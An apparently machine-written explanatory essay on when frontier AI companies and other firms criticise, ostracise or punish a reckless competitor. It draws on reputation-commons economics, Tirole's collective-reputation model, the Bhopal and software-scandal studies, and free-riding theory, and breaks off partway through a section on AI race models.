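# When rival AI firms police or ostracize a reckless competitor

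## What can firms do to a competitor they consider reckless?

In July 2025, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised Elon Musk's xAI for releasing an AI model without publishing any report on its safety tests. When do firms criticise each other like this, and does it work?

The public often cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one in the same industry, so an accident at one chemical plant can drive customers away from other chemical manufacturers or bring new regulation on all of them. Firms in that position sometimes punish the careless one themselves. A *peer sanction* is any penalty that firms deliberately impose on a competitor for breaking a norm, from a critical post on social media to expulsion from an industry body. *Ostracism* is a peer sanction in which competitors refuse the offender membership, information, supply or business.

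Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok. They usually publish a *system card* with each new model, a report on its performance, its limitations and the dangers found in testing. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called these cards an industry standard. A missing card can cause a dispute because outsiders have few other ways to learn what a company checked before release.

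A *trade association* is a body that competing firms fund to pursue their common interests, sometimes with a code that members must follow. The closest equivalent in frontier AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit with the American tax status of a business league. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony to Congress from the Forum's executive director, listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum is small, with revenue of $3 million in the 2025 financial year and a board of six, one executive from each member, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Its three mandates, which do not include disciplining members, are to identify good safety practice, advance safety research and help companies and governments share information.

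An industry goes further with *self-regulation*, writing rules and applying them to its own firms. Frontier AI companies took some steps towards this in late 2026. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) relayed reports that the body's standards would cover pre-release tests, incident reports and the certification of outside auditors. Nobody had yet said what the body could do to a company that ignored its standards.

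The same month, xAI and five other companies signed a White House pledge on audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described the pledge as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the signatories agreed on deadlines, including 31 December 2026 for hiring an external auditor. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges remain voluntary, and the main penalty for a signatory that ignores them may be the disapproval of the government and the other five companies.

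### The range of responses

A firm that thinks a competitor reckless has roughly seven options, here from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Say nothing. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he had not wanted to post about Grok because he worked for a competitor, according to Al-Sibai, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*.
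2. Apply pressure in private. One company's head of safety might, for instance, write to a counterpart and ask to see the test results.
3. Leave the criticism to employees. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called xAI's missing documentation "reckless" in a post on X.
4. Criticise as a company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers by name (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of copying its model Claude through fraudulent accounts.
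5. Refuse to share information or do business. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred any company in which Chinese firms hold more than half the ownership, wherever that company operates.
6. Refuse or withdraw membership. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page asks for evidence of safety reviews that can delay or suspend a release, so the Forum has grounds to turn away an applicant that has none.
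7. Ask the state to act. OpenAI took its complaint about DeepSeek's copying to the House Select Committee on China, as Just Security recounted.

The order is only approximate, because the same step can hurt one firm badly and another hardly at all. Loss of membership in an industry body is the clearest example. American law requires most brokerage firms to belong to FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels can lose its business. No law requires an AI developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, and a developer outside it can still sell its models. But that developer is left out of the members' March 2025 agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. This might matter a lot to a company whose models have a flaw that its competitors have already found.

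A company's absence from an industry group is also weak evidence of ostracism. xAI was not among the six members that Meserole named in June 2026, but there is no public sign that it applied or that the Forum turned it down. The Forum's membership criteria, which include a safety record and three years of financial support, could keep a company out or leave it uninterested in joining.

A company acting alone may usually choose its own customers, but when several competitors agree not to deal with another firm, they form a *group boycott*, which competition law often forbids. Even sharing safety information is legally uncertain enough that Meserole asked Congress for clear guidance on what antitrust law permits.

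But commercial need can discourage firms from criticizing a competitor publicly. In May 2026, ten months after Marks's post, Anthropic leased all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to SpaceX, the Musk company into which xAI had merged. Earlier that year, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the deal, he wrote that nobody he met at Anthropic had "set off my evil detector". Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* recorded this change of tone. The lease does not show whether Anthropic's opinion of xAI's safety work had changed. But a company that rents computers from a competitor has a new reason to keep its complaints private, and the competitor has a reason to be polite in return.

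### Four distinctions

Criticism from a company's employees differs from criticism by the company itself. The headline of Al-Sibai's article describes OpenAI and Anthropic as "horrified" by xAI, but the critics it quotes from those companies are two researchers posting under their own names. An employer risks little when an employee posts, and it can disown the post. A company statement usually passes through lawyers and executives and invites a reply in kind, so it is much better evidence that the firm has decided to penalize a competitor. Motive is harder to judge in either case. Barak insisted that "it's not about competition", and he may well have been right about himself, but people who work for a company generally have some stake in how it does against its competitors.

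Breaking an industry norm is also different from breaking the law. When xAI released Grok 4, the expectation of a system card rested largely on voluntary pledges. Several companies had promised such reports at the White House in July 2023, but xAI had not publicly joined them. It did sign a set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, including one to be open about risk assessments, as Nolan noted. The charge against it was therefore that it had broken a promise and a custom. In the autumn of 2025, California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examines how the state should carry it out. Competitors' disapproval adds less when a regulator can punish the conduct under a statute, but it may be the only penalty when no statute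 applies.

A complaint about safety can be hard to separate from a complaint about business. Anthropic made both when it objected to the three Chinese developers' use of *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic called that use legitimate. But it said the three developers had broken its terms of service, generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and so acquired capabilities at a fraction of the usual cost. It also raised a safety objection, that models built this way were unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people using AI to make bioweapons or mount cyberattacks. The first objection is about copying, and it would stand even if the copies kept every safeguard. When a firm makes both complaints, it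 helps to ask which one it would drop if the other were resolved.

Sometimes a firm cuts off a rival almost entirely to enforce a commercial norm. In 2025 Anthropic ended OpenAI's access to Claude but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The Decoder reported that Anthropic did not make clear whether OpenAI would qualify. OpenAI called the decision "disappointing". One frontier AI company refused to do business with another, but it would be a mistake to count this as a sanction for recklessness.

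Finally, it matters whether the target is a newcomer or an established firm. Established firms tend to write the norms, and the norms tend to suit them. A company that already employs a large safety staff, for example, can more easily meet a demand for long safety documentation. A newcomer therefore has some reason to suspect that a safety complaint is really a barrier to entry, especially when the accusers have had lapses of their own. Google and OpenAI had both released models before the accompanying system cards. Marks conceded that the two had "issues", but argued that they at least tested their models and wrote up the findings, whereas xAI did not. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

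Newcomers can also accuse larger firms. In an interview, Uljan Sharka, head of the European AI company Domyn, accused OpenAI and Anthropic of lying about safety (VandeHei, 2026, *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety*). Sharka has as much commercial interest in that accusation as the larger companies have in theirs. A small firm can criticise a competitor or go to the state, but it usually has too little to withhold for a refusal to deal to have much effect.

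### Restraint and reputation management

To say that a peer sanction "worked" is to make three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The target has to change its conduct. An apology is not enough, and a new document may not be either. Suppose a company responds to critics by publishing a system card for a model it has already released, but runs no further tests and adds no safeguards. It now complies with the norm, and outsiders know more, but it is taking the same risks. Even full compliance does not require much. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that none of the major companies, including those that publish system cards, was dealing adequately with the risks of advanced models.

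Pressure from competitors, rather than from courts, regulators or customers, must also have caused the change. This is usually the hardest part to show, because criticism from competitors tends to arrive together with bad press, lawsuits and official inquiries. If an AI company began publishing safety frameworks in January 2026, its competitors' scorn might be the reason, but SB 53, which took effect that month, is the simpler explanation. The case is stronger if the change came before any legal deadline. It is stronger still if other firms that behaved the same way and faced the same law and customers, but escaped their competitors' criticism, did not change.

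Exclusion also has to lower total risk, rather than move it to another firm. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers shows how this could go wrong. A company that loses access to Claude may turn to a model from DeepSeek or Moonshot. If Anthropic is right that copied models tend to lack safeguards, some of that use has moved to less safe systems. The ban may still have been justified on grounds of national security, or to keep capabilities out of certain hands. But judging whether it lowered overall risk requires looking at everyone who builds and uses these models, not only the excluded companies. A ban may also fail to keep customers out. Five months after tightening its rules, Anthropic described resale networks that replaced each banned account with a new one, and one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

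When all three claims hold, the sanction has produced *restraint*. The alternative explanation is *reputation management*, in which the firms that impose the sanction look better while the conduct they condemned continues. They have distanced themselves publicly from the offender, reassured customers, and perhaps persuaded a legislature that the industry can regulate itself, none of which requires the target to do anything.

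Critics of the frontier AI companies already see much of their safety talk as self-serving. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down in an essay. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, replied that there was no substantive sign of Anthropic reining in its own development. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked what the companies stood to gain from their warnings. Both pieces are only indirect evidence about sanctions on a competitor, because they concern what companies say about their own technology. But the same suspicion easily extends to sanctions, since a firm that gains from sounding careful gains more when it can contrast itself with a careless competitor.

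Criticizing a competitor can both restrain it and improve the critic's reputation. Suppose xAI had responded to the criticism of July 2025 by running new tests, publishing them and holding back a feature that did badly. Its conduct would have improved, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have looked like the responsible members of the industry. Their gain in reputation would not cancel the gain in safety, and the prospect of it might even have motivated the criticism that led to the improvement. Punishing a competitor takes effort and invites retaliation, so a firm that expected nothing in return would often stay silent. Sincerity is also a poor guide to whether criticism will work, because a researcher with no thought of competition can fail to change the competitor's behavior, while a company with purely commercial motives can succeed.

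The public can see a firm condemn a competitor and can see any credit the firm earns for it, but the competitor's own staff may be the only people who know whether it then tested its next model more carefully.

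## When does one firm's misconduct hurt its competitors, and when does it help them?

One firm's misconduct can hurt its competitors by lowering their *shared reputation*, the part of each firm's standing that depends on how the public sees the whole industry. But misconduct also drives away the offender's customers, many of whom go to competitors. Both kinds of effect on other firms are called *spillovers*. A firm's motive for punishing a reckless competitor depends a lot on which effect is larger.

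### The reputation commons

In a 2002 book chapter, the management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett compared an industry's reputation to a commons, a resource such as a fishery that many people use and nobody can easily close to others. Someone who overfishes keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock. Similarly, in a *reputation commons*, a firm that skimps on safety keeps all the money it saves, but its competitors share the blame if an accident follows. Firms also have little incentive to repair the industry's reputation, because a firm that spends money on improving it cannot stop the others from benefiting.

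Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, argued that one firm's misconduct hurts its competitors because outsiders find it difficult to judge how well a firm performs and to compare it with others. If they could do both, activists would target the worst polluters, customers would reward the cleanest firms, and a careful company would have little to fear from a careless one. Outsiders who can do neither target companies more or less at random, often choosing the largest. A careful firm can publish its own figures, but these mean little if no competitor publishes comparable ones, and they may even attract activists by giving them something to scrutinise. An AI company that reports an alarming test result runs a similar risk if its competitors report nothing.

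### Tirole's model

*A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) models how a group's reputation and its members' conduct affect each other. The paper mainly discusses corruption, but the suppliers in its model could equally be firms in one industry.

In each period, every supplier meets a new buyer. The buyer can offer a valuable contract, which hurts her badly if the supplier cheats, or a safer contract that is worth less to both of them. Some suppliers never cheat, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it benefits them. The buyer knows how common each type is but has incomplete information about the supplier she meets. In the simplest version of the model, if that supplier has ever cheated, she finds out with probability *x*. She also cannot tell how long the supplier has been in business.

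An opportunist gains an amount *G* each time it cheats. If a buyer finds out, it gets the safe contract instead of the valuable one and loses the difference, *V*. As long as buyers trust suppliers with clean records, honesty pays when

*G* < *δxV*

where *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks future income to allow for impatience and for the chance of going out of business. If buyers almost never learn about past cheating, *x* is close to zero and nobody but the incorruptible stays honest. If they always learn about it, they have no need to consider the group at all. Collective reputation matters in between.

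In an illustrative population, 30% of suppliers are honest, 10% are dishonest and 60% are opportunists. Buyers detect past cheating half the time, and a fifth of suppliers are replaced each period. If the opportunists behave, a supplier with no known offence will be honest about 94% of the time, so buyers offer the valuable contract and the opportunists have a reason to keep their records clean. If the opportunists cheat, that figure falls to about 42%, and a buyer who wants better than even odds will offer everyone the safe contract. A clean record then brings no benefit, so the opportunists have no reason to stop cheating. Both situations can persist with the same mix of suppliers and the same quality of information.

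A group can also get stuck in the bad situation after a single lapse. Tirole considered a case in which an unusual temptation leads every supplier to cheat in one period, and then conditions return to normal.

1. The suppliers who cheated have stained their records. Cheating again does not make exposure any likelier, so they carry on.
2. Buyers know that many such suppliers are about, and for some time they distrust even those with clean records.
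3. New suppliers look the same as old ones and inherit the suspicion. If it will last long enough, honesty costs them more than they can expect to earn back later, so they cheat too.
4. The next newcomers face the same suspicion and make the same choice.

A one-period crackdown can fail for the same reason. The damage need not be permanent, and the published version, *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), gives the conditions under which a group can rebuild its reputation.

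Tirole also considered a group that can expel its members, using the example of a worker-owned firm whose customers see only the average quality of its goods. The workers can sometimes find out who did shoddy work and fire them, but this threat deters people only if membership is worth keeping. Workers have a lot to lose when the firm's good reputation lets it charge high prices. They lose little by being fired from a firm with a bad reputation, so the shoddy work continues and the reputation stays bad. If the same holds for industries, ostracism will be weakest where the industry's reputation is already poor.

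The model doesn't capture how firms can gain from a competitor's disgrace, or how one bad firm can badly damage a whole industry's reputation. Each buyer in the model deals only with the supplier she meets, so no supplier gains business when another is disgraced. The group's reputation follows its members' average conduct, so one bad firm among many would hardly matter. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a case study of European chlorine companies, argues that industry reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good. The usual example of such a good is a sea wall, which protects only as well as its lowest stretch. On this view, the careful firms' efforts are largely wasted until the worst firm improves, which gives them a much stronger reason to deal with that firm.

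### Where the customers go

In a 2021 study of American packaged software, Ivana Naumovska and Dovev Lavie measured both the harm to competitors from shared blame and their competitive gain. INSEAD Knowledge's *When Scandal Hits, It Pays to Resemble the Villain* describes the study, which followed 242 listed companies from 1991 to 2001. During those years the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, took 16 enforcement actions against firms in the industry for misrepresenting their finances. For each action, Naumovska and Lavie compared share price changes over three days with the changes they would otherwise have expected.

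The accused firms lost 30.8% of their market value on average, or $447 million. Their competitors lost only 2.0%, or $78 million each, but there were about 76 of them for every accused firm, so their combined loss was about $5.9 billion, some thirteen times what the accused firm lost. A few very large companies may account for much of this, and three days is a short time, but small losses per firm can still add up to a large loss for an industry.

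The loss depended on how much a competitor's products overlapped with the accused firm's. Naumovska and Lavie sorted the companies' products into 464 functions and scored each competitor's overlap from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). A competitor at 0.59 did about half a percentage point worse than one at the average of 0.26, a difference of nearly $19 million. At higher levels of overlap the pattern reversed, and above about 0.9 competitors gained on balance. Only five or six of the 76 were that close. Hedge funds and mutual funds bought more shares in the close competitors after a scandal, while banks and insurers did not, which suggests that the more expert investors saw which firms would gain the accused firm's customers. The exact turning point is somewhat uncertain because it rests on 16 scandals and a handful of close competitors in each.

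In Sweden, the firms least like the offender gained from its scandal. Stefan Jonsson, Henrich Greve and Takako Fujiwara-Greve (2009) studied the fall of Skandia, one of the country's oldest financial groups, and INSEAD Knowledge's *On the loss of legitimacy and contagion of scandals* recounts their findings. In January 2002 Skandia sold its asset management business for about $320 million. The sale was legal, but much of the business's value came from managing the money behind Skandia's own insurance and pension policies, and the public felt that the company had kept its policyholders' money. Reports followed of illegal bonuses, cheap flats for managers' relatives and home renovations at the company's expense.

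Jonsson and colleagues found that customers also withdrew money from mutual funds run by other companies, and that the more a company resembled Skandia in its organisation or line of business, the more it lost. Withdrawals were largest when newspapers covered Skandia most. Money moved from funds run by subsidiaries of Swedish insurers to independent and foreign-owned funds. The suspicion seems to have been undeserved, at least in terms of returns. Funds with large withdrawals did not perform worse, and some customers who left at the height of the coverage missed above-average returns.

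Resemblance to the offender helped some software companies but hurt Swedish fund managers, probably because the two studies measured different kinds of resemblance. A company that sells similar software is well placed to take over an offender's customers, but the similarity is little evidence that it also falsifies its accounts. In Sweden, almost any fund could take a saver's money, but only some had owners that resembled Skandia. A competitor should therefore do best when it sells a close substitute for the offender's product but lacks the trait that people blame for the scandal. This is an inference from comparing the two studies, and testing it would require an industry in which both kinds of resemblance vary.

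### Share prices after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Writers on the reputation commons, including Lenox, use it as a prime example of shared blame because other chemical companies' shares fell too. Kalra, Henderson and Raines (1995) measured the fall in *Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster*. They divided listed American chemical companies into Union Carbide, firms that used cyanates or isocyanates (the chemical family that includes the Bhopal gas), and all others. They estimated how each group's shares normally moved with the stock market and counted any departure from this pattern as the effect of the disaster.

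| Change in share price beyond normal market movement | First five trading days | By trading day 10 | By trading day 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Carbide | −25.7% | −31.9% | −25.7% |
| Firms using similar chemicals | −1.9% | −2.7% | +1.1% |
| Other chemical firms | −1.2% | −1.7% | +0.2% |

The evidence is surprisingly weak for such a famous example. The competitors' losses over the first five days were statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and had disappeared by day 20, while Union Carbide bore nearly all of the lasting loss. Firms using similar chemicals lost more than the others, as expected, but the gap of 0.7 percentage points over five days is well within the ordinary noise in their share prices.

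Some competitors may also have gained without the average showing it. Union Carbide stopped making the gas, which it used in its own pesticides, and DuPont and Shell sold competing products to soybean farmers. If investors expected those two companies to gain, their share prices would have offset losses elsewhere in the average. A share price also reflects only what investors expect a company to earn. Congress, unions and environmental groups were calling for investigations of American plants, and a chemical executive could reasonably have worried about such investigations long after the company's share price had recovered.

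Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, also found that other chemical firms' shares fell after Bhopal, but that the drop was smaller for firms that had already disclosed more about their environmental record. This fits the idea that information lets outsiders tell firms apart, but the firms that disclosed more may instead have been better prepared for new regulation.

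### Net spillover

A competitor's *net spillover* is the value of the customers it gains minus the money it loses from its share of the blame. It can lose money this way if its own customers lose confidence or if the government imposes rules on the whole industry.

Suppose an offender loses customers worth $60 million a year in profit to its competitors. A firm selling a close substitute gains $20 million of that but loses $10 million as distrust spreads to its own customers, leaving it $10 million ahead. If there is also a one in four chance of a new rule that would cost the firm $60 million a year, the expected cost is $15 million, which puts it $5 million behind. A more distant competitor that gained only $2 million and lost the same $10 million to distrust would be $8 million behind even without the rule.

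The number of competitors matters because they share the customers who leave the offending firm. *Financial Misrepresentation and Its Impact on Rivals* found that competitors gained from a fraud accusation in less competitive industries and lost in more competitive ones. The losses mattered more when the accusation was severe and when the competitor was itself opaque. The result on opacity matches the one on disclosure after Bhopal, because outsiders who can learn about a firm directly have less need to judge it by a competitor's conduct.

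Publicity can help or hurt competitors, and its overall effect is harder to determine. Customers must hear of a scandal before they leave the offender, so some publicity helps its competitors. But as coverage grows, it reaches people who know little about the industry and draw few distinctions between its firms. In Sweden, withdrawals from innocent funds rose with the coverage. Large, well-known competitors are also easier targets for such suspicion.

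The prospect of industry-wide regulation can outweigh these effects. *The BP Oil Spill* found that other oil and gas companies operating in American waters lost value after the 2010 spill, whereas an earlier study found that oil companies gained value after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill of 1989. One plausible reason is that the American government suspended deepwater drilling for every operator in 2010, including those that had done nothing wrong, while a tanker accident gave it less reason to stop drilling. Fuel prices and other conditions also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Banks' Reputation Commons* describes a clearer case in American brewing. When a state banned alcohol, the number of breweries in neighbouring states rose, but once too many of a state's neighbours had bans, its own number of breweries fell because the bans threatened the legitimacy of brewing itself.

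A competitor that already does what a new rule requires pays little to comply, and may gain when other firms have to catch up.

There are few frontier AI companies, and customers can often switch chatbots quite easily, so the close competitors of a disgraced company stand to gain. But the public may well blame AI in general for an accident, and legislators could respond with rules for all developers. A small scandal at one company might therefore help its competitors, while a large one might hurt them.

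### Repair or separation

A firm that expects to share the blame can try to repair the industry's reputation or to separate itself from the offender. Barnett (2006), in *Finding a Working Balance Between Competitive and Communal Strategies*, described how firms divide limited resources between improving their own position and improving the position they share with rivals. According to Paruchuri and Misangyi (2015), in *Investor Perceptions of Financial Misconduct*, investors first extend one firm's guilt to its industry and then attribute it to particular bystander firms. Repair aims to prevent the first step, while separation accepts that the industry looks bad and aims to prevent the second.

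Repair usually means common standards, inspections, or help for the firm most likely to fail next. It helps most when activists or legislators threaten the whole industry, and *Managing Industry Reputation* notes that firms may then cooperate despite their rivalry. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, treated self-regulation as a response to this kind of shared risk.

*Public condemnation* is open criticism of a competitor by a company or by its employees speaking for themselves. It mainly serves separation, by showing outsiders that the speaker differs from the offender, and the speaker gets most of the credit. It does much less for the industry's common standing and can damage it, because it spreads news of the failure and leads people to ask who else works that way. A firm that cared only about the industry's name would often do better to approach the offender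 privately. The main exception is condemnation by the industry as a body, which can reassure the public that the industry polices itself. Condemnation might also repair the common standing indirectly, by making the offender behave better.

To separate itself from a competitor, a firm also needs a difference that outsiders can check, because a careless firm can condemn a competitor as easily as a careful one can. When Samuel Marks of Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a system card, anyone could look up whether Anthropic published such cards. A claim to have a better safety culture would have been much harder to verify. Criticising a competitor also invites people to examine the critic's own record, so a firm with recent lapses has good reason to keep quiet.

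These spillovers complicate the hope that competitors will restrain each other. A firm with a positive net spillover gains from a competitor's disgrace, so it has a commercial reason to publicise the misconduct but not to prevent it. If the net spillover is negative, the firm would like the misconduct to stop, but may also be content if nobody hears about it. The loudest critics could therefore be the firms that lose least from the conduct they criticise. Whether either kind of firm will take on the burden of punishing the offender is a separate question.

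### Harm that does not pass through reputation

The losses described so far depend on what outsiders believe, but some misconduct harms competitors directly. If a careless AI company released a system that helped someone start a pandemic, the staff, customers and owners of every other AI company could be among the victims. Although this loss would look like a very large case of shared blame, it would not depend on outsiders blaming the other companies.

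One way to separate the two is to imagine that everyone knew which company was at fault and blamed no other. After Bhopal, this would have removed most of the threat to other chemical companies, because their plants and workers were unharmed. After a pandemic, it would remove almost none of the harm, so being distinguishable from the offender would not protect a firm the way it does against shared blame.

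A firm that fears for its reputation can wait until a competitor fails and then distance itself, but one that fears the catastrophe itself has to change the competitor's conduct beforehand. It gains nothing from condemning the competitor if the risk stays the same. Everyone else who might be harmed has the same interest in stopping the offender and the same temptation to leave the effort to others. Competitors may understand the danger sooner than most people, but preventing a shared catastrophe brings them no private reward.

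## When is it worth a firm's while to punish a competitor?

Firms that would share the blame for a competitor's scandal all want to prevent it, but if one firm does the work, the others get the same protection without helping. Whether any firm acts depends on how much of the benefit it would receive itself and on what else it stands to gain.

### A decision rule

Firm *i* has reason to punish a reckless competitor by itself if

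Δ*p* × *L*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ > *c*ᵢ

Here Δ*p* is the amount by which the punishment lowers the chance of a scandal, and *L*ᵢ is what a scandal would cost the firm. Its private competitive gain, such as customers who leave the target, is *g*ᵢ, and *c*ᵢ is its cost of punishing. The industry as a whole benefits if the same reduction, multiplied by everyone's losses, exceeds that cost:

Δ*p* × (*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ) > *c*ᵢ

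The industry's sum leaves out the competitive gain because a customer who moves from one firm to another adds nothing to the total. It also leaves out harm to the public, so a punishment that isn't worthwhile for the industry may still be worthwhile for society. *L*ᵢ is negative for a firm with a positive net spillover, which would gain from the scandal on balance.

A firm that punishes a competitor faces four main risks. The competitor may retaliate, for example by publicising the firm's failures or hiring away its staff. The firm may also face legal trouble, since a false accusation can lead to a defamation suit and a joint refusal to deal may be an illegal group boycott. If the two do business with each other, the firm can lose a customer or a supplier, which Anthropic has to consider now that it rents a data centre from SpaceX. Finally, criticising a competitor draws scrutiny to the firm's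 own record.

Suppose that five established firms would each lose $2 billion if a careless sixth firm caused a scandal. Any of the five could spend $60 million to condemn it, which would cut the chance of a scandal by one percentage point. That reduction is worth $100 million to the group, but only $20 million to the firm that speaks, which would end up $40 million worse off. All five are in the same position, so none of them condemns the sixth firm.

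Small changes to the example reverse the result:

| Situation (amounts in $ million) | Firm's gain from lower risk | Customers won | Cost | Does a firm act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five equal losses | 20 | 0 | 60 | No |
| Equal losses, and condemnation wins customers | 20 | 50 | 60 | Yes |
| One firm bears $7 billion of the $10 billion loss | 70 | 0 | 60 | Yes, that firm alone |
| Condemnation wins customers but does not change the target's conduct | 0 | 70 | 60 | Yes |

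Condemning a reckless competitor is weak evidence that a firm cares about safety, because a firm that only wants the competitor's customers can publish the same statement. Suppose that 90% of firms with a real concern for safety would condemn the competitor, and so would 80% of firms that only wanted its customers. If the two motives seemed equally likely beforehand, the condemnation should raise the estimated chance of a safety motive only from 50% to about 53%.

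Silence is also weak evidence of indifference. Each of the five firms in the example has $20 million at stake in the scandal and still keeps quiet. The most informative cases are those where a firm punishes a competitor at a commercial loss, say by turning down a profitable contract, because the wish to win customers can't explain that choice.

### Free-riding and the largest firm

*Free-riding* means benefiting from a sanction while leaving others to impose it. The economist Mancur Olson made the problem famous in 1965 and later summarised the theory in a dictionary entry, *collective action* (Olson, 2008). If a group's members share an interest, anything that serves it benefits all of them, whether or not they helped. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, but in a group of a million each gets only a millionth, so a rational member does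 nothing.

Olson identified two conditions that can make collective action possible. One is a small group. If an industry has only two large firms, each gets a good part of the benefit of anything it does for both, and each notices what the other does, so they have a reason to bargain. The other is a *selective incentive*, a reward or penalty that depends on whether a member contributed. For example, labour unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations offer their members publications, certification and insurance. In the worked example, customers provide the selective incentive, because lower risk benefits all five firms but only the firm that speaks wins the $50 million.

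A firm is also more likely to act alone when it has much more to lose than the others. In the example, condemnation costs 60% of what it is worth to the group, so a firm whose only motive is lower risk will act alone only if it bears more than 60% of the total loss. A firm with $7 billion at stake meets that condition, and the other four then get $30 million of protection between them without paying anything. Olson called this the "exploitation of the great by the small".

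But an industry that relies on its largest firm to police everyone will usually get too little policing. If cutting the risk by a second percentage point cost $80 million, the group would still gain $100 million from it, but the largest firm would gain only $70 million, so it would stop after the first.

Firms could also share the cost. If four of the five equal firms paid $15 million each, each would come out $5 million ahead, and the fifth would get its $20 million benefit for free. Each of the four would rather be the fifth, but if one dropped out, the other three would have to pay $20 million each, would only break even, and might well give up. Fear of that outcome can keep all four paying. Lenox cited a similar theoretical result, in which firms join a self-regulatory scheme because they expect it to fail without them. However, the firms would have to coordinate against a competitor,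 which attracts the attention of antitrust authorities.

### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from punishing a competitor even if it wins none of the competitor's customers. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) pointed out that it is often easier for a predator to increase its rivals' costs than to cut prices, which economists had long thought of as the main form of predation. In price-cutting, a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals fail, then recovers the money by charging more. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable even if they stay in the market, because they produce less and the predator can immediately raise its price or its market share. The predator also doesn't need a cash reserve to outlast them.

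"Raising Rivals' Costs" (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) includes product standards and regulations among its examples, since a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing. Another example is an industry-wide wage agreement, which hurts small firms that rely on labour more than it hurts large ones that rely on machines.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The strategy is sure to be profitable if it raises the price the dominant firm can charge for its current output by more than it raises that firm's average cost. Suppose a safety rule adds $1 to a large developer's cost of serving each customer and $4 to each small developer's. The small developers cut back, and the market price rises by $2. The large developer now earns $1 more from each customer it already had. The price rises less when customers are more willing to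 do without the product. If they would all leave rather than pay more, the large developer gains nothing.

Safety testing may work differently, because much of its cost is fixed. A $50 million annual testing programme costs 50 cents per customer for a company with 100 million customers and $50 per customer for one with a million. The small company can't recover that cost by cutting output, so it may leave the market or never enter. Salop and Scheffman treated this as the same strategy, with the higher average cost acting as a barrier to entry.

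None of this shows that a given safety norm is a pretext, since a rule can burden small firms and also prevent accidents. Salop and Scheffman concluded that cost-raising strategies usually harm consumers through higher prices, but they allowed an exception if the strategy also makes the product more attractive. A standard that gave people good reason to trust AI products might qualify. The theory also fits a dispute between large firms poorly, because it assumes that the victims are small. It adds another source of private gain to the decision rule, which grows with the burden on the target whether or not that burden makes anybody safer.

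### Punishment in models of an AI race

Starting with *To regulate or not* (2019), The Anh Han and colleagues have modelled AI development as a race in which developers can save time by skipping safety precautions. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) then extended the model to let careful developers punish reckless ones.

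Two developers race over many rounds, choosing in each round to be safe or unsafe. A safe developer pays a cost *c* and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a higher speed *s*. They split a small income each round in proportion to their speeds, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. But an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has earned, which happens with probability *p*ᵣ if it never took precautions. In the main examples, the cost of safety is 1, the income is 4 per round, the prize is 10,000, and a race takes about 100 rounds at safe speed. A population of 100 players plays this game repeatedly, and players tend to copy those doing well.

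Two unsafe developers finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones, but keep their winnings with probability 1 − *p*ᵣ, where *p*ᵣ is the risk of disaster. Both are better off being unsafe as long as *p*ᵣ is below 1 − 1/*s*, which is 33% when *s* is 1.5.

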